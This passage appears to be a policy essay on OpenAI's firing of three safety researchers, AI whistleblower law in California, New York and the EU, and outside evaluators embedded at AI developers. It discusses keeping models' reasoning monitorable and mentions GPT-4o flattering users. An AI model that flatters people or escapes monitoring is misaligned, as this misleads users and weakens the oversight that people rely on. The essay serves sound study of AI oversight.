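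Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

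| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed all three | Both sides agree |
| Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation | Reported by Forlini and in the researchers' letter |
| The three broke clear rules on sensitive information | OpenAI asserts it, and they dispute it |
| OpenAI fired Korbak over his communication with METR | He says OpenAI told him so; OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when asked |
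| They leaked news of a less monitorable model design to The Information, a news site | They deny it and don't know who did |
| The dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak | The three fear so, from what they know of former colleagues |

On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about three researchers described as "apparent whistleblowers". According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly fired them after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another safety organization. All three deny having passed confidential company information to outsiders. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and to say whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

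"Whistleblower" may be the wrong word for the three, since none of them describes being fired for reporting a particular danger, and they deny leaking anything. They could also have broken a rule while doing useful safety work, and then both sides would be partly right. The disappearing messages prove little, because disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they may have contained evidence that would have helped one side or the other.

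An independent reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could resolve some of this. Wang's request to the IT department and the rules that applied when Korbak wrote to METR should both be dated. The reviewer could also check how OpenAI treated other staff who mishandled similar information but had no contact with safety groups. If it usually gave them a warning, its explanation would look weaker.

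Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues if they don't know which act led to it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. An employer may have good reasons not to discuss individuals in public, but it can still publish the rule.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch is an advocate who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, and sides with the researchers on facts that nobody outside the company has established. But a narrower argument, that OpenAI currently both judges the case and holds most of the evidence, doesn't depend on who is right.

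### What the law protects

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | SB 53 | Section 740 of the labour law; the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own | Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act |
| What staff can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws |
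| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | A supervisor or public body | An internal channel or public authority, and sometimes the public |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and many individual contractors | Workers, former workers, the self-employed, and people working for contractors and suppliers |

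SB 53 is the only one of these written for companies that build the most advanced AI, but it is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A GPT-4o tester who felt that the model flattered people would probably not have qualified for protection. Staff outside safety roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

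The three dismissed researchers probably held the kind of job that SB 53 covers. But the law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, and METR, an outside evaluator, is neither. An employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator therefore can't count on SB 53 for protection, even if the concern is correct and the evaluator is best able to check it.

SB 53 also leaves out contractors and data workers, who label training data and rate a model's answers, often for an outside firm. They may see dangerous answers before anyone else. Ed Stackhouse rated Bard's answers for Appen, a Google contractor. In 2023 he wrote to the US Congress that the pace of the work could make Bard dangerous. Appen soon fired him and several colleagues, citing business conditions.

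New York's general law would cover some contractors, but many data workers are employees of a supplier, which makes it harder to hold the AI developer responsible. The EU directive's wording deals with this best, since it explicitly includes people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, but it may be of little use to someone who labels data in Kenya for a company in California.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened an encrypted tool that lets people report anonymously. Anonymity may help workers the law doesn't protect.

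### The developers' own channels

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the reporter on the investigation every month and tell its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. These requirements are stricter than those of most hospital channels, and they address both fear of punishment and the belief that reporting won't lead to action, two common reasons staff stay silent.

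OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy includes an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. That year Anthropic committed in its safety policy to let staff anonymously report failures to follow that policy, and to provide a way to take reports to the board if they concerned the official in charge.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in its July 2025 AI Safety Index and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute mostly assessed documents, though, and OpenAI's later troubles show how little outsiders can learn from them. The company had published its policy, yet employees' warnings about monitoring reportedly led to no action. Figures on how many safety reports each developer receives, confirms and acts on would be more useful, even without details of individual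 cases.

### Secrecy and reporting

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking for more freedom to report concerns. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They wanted companies not to punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

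The signatories, whose letter appears in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, accepted limits on what employees could publish. They agreed that companies may protect trade secrets, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one exists, to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. A report about an unfixed security hole can help attackers, and a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain instructions for making one. Logs may include users' private conversations. Leaks can also harm safety work. Korbak and colleagues complain that the article in The Information undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor.

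These reasons justify restricting who sees the evidence, but not keeping the conclusion secret. A regulator could learn a great deal from a hypothetical finding that OpenAI ran a third of its tests without a working monitor, and publishing it would help an attacker very little. An outside evaluator who can see the evidence and publish only the conclusion could inform regulators while keeping the evidence confidential.

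OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four outside organizations whose staff will assess its models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

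The rule on what employees tell Apollo is stricter. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule is a reasonable guard against rumours, and Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse without cause.

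Limited access to employees is a bigger weakness. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, even if the employee fears the company's reaction. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September.

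OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is still worth welcoming because it is voluntary. That seems fair, since the programme is mainly for testing models and was not designed as a reporting channel.

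It could become one with fairly small changes:

1. Any employee, contractor or data worker may contact the evaluator without approval. The evaluator keeps the person's name from the company and deletes it after follow-up, as NASA does with pilots' reports.
2. The person describes the problem and where to look, such as a particular test run and date, but doesn't take documents out of the company.
3. The evaluator examines the records on the company's premises. If they confirm the claim, it no longer depends on the employee's word.
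4. The company gets a fixed time to repair any security hole and to ask for secrets to be removed. Someone independent of both settles disputes.
5. The evaluator publishes whether the claim held up, or that the company refused access to the records.

Under this arrangement, the two employees who worried about monitoring could have told the evaluator which tests to examine, and no manager with a release date to meet could have stopped the check. The GPT-4o testers could have used it too, though the evaluator would first have needed to help them identify what felt wrong.

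The company could still reasonably worry that a dishonest employee could send evaluators on pointless searches, and that each additional person with access to the records might leak them. As on a small hospital ward, the details of a report may also reveal who made it.

The evaluator must also have access to the right records. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers, so a warning about a smaller run might fall outside it. In the current projects, Apollo's team will stay for only four months and Transluce's for six weeks, so the evaluators may have left by the time an employee notices a fault next summer.
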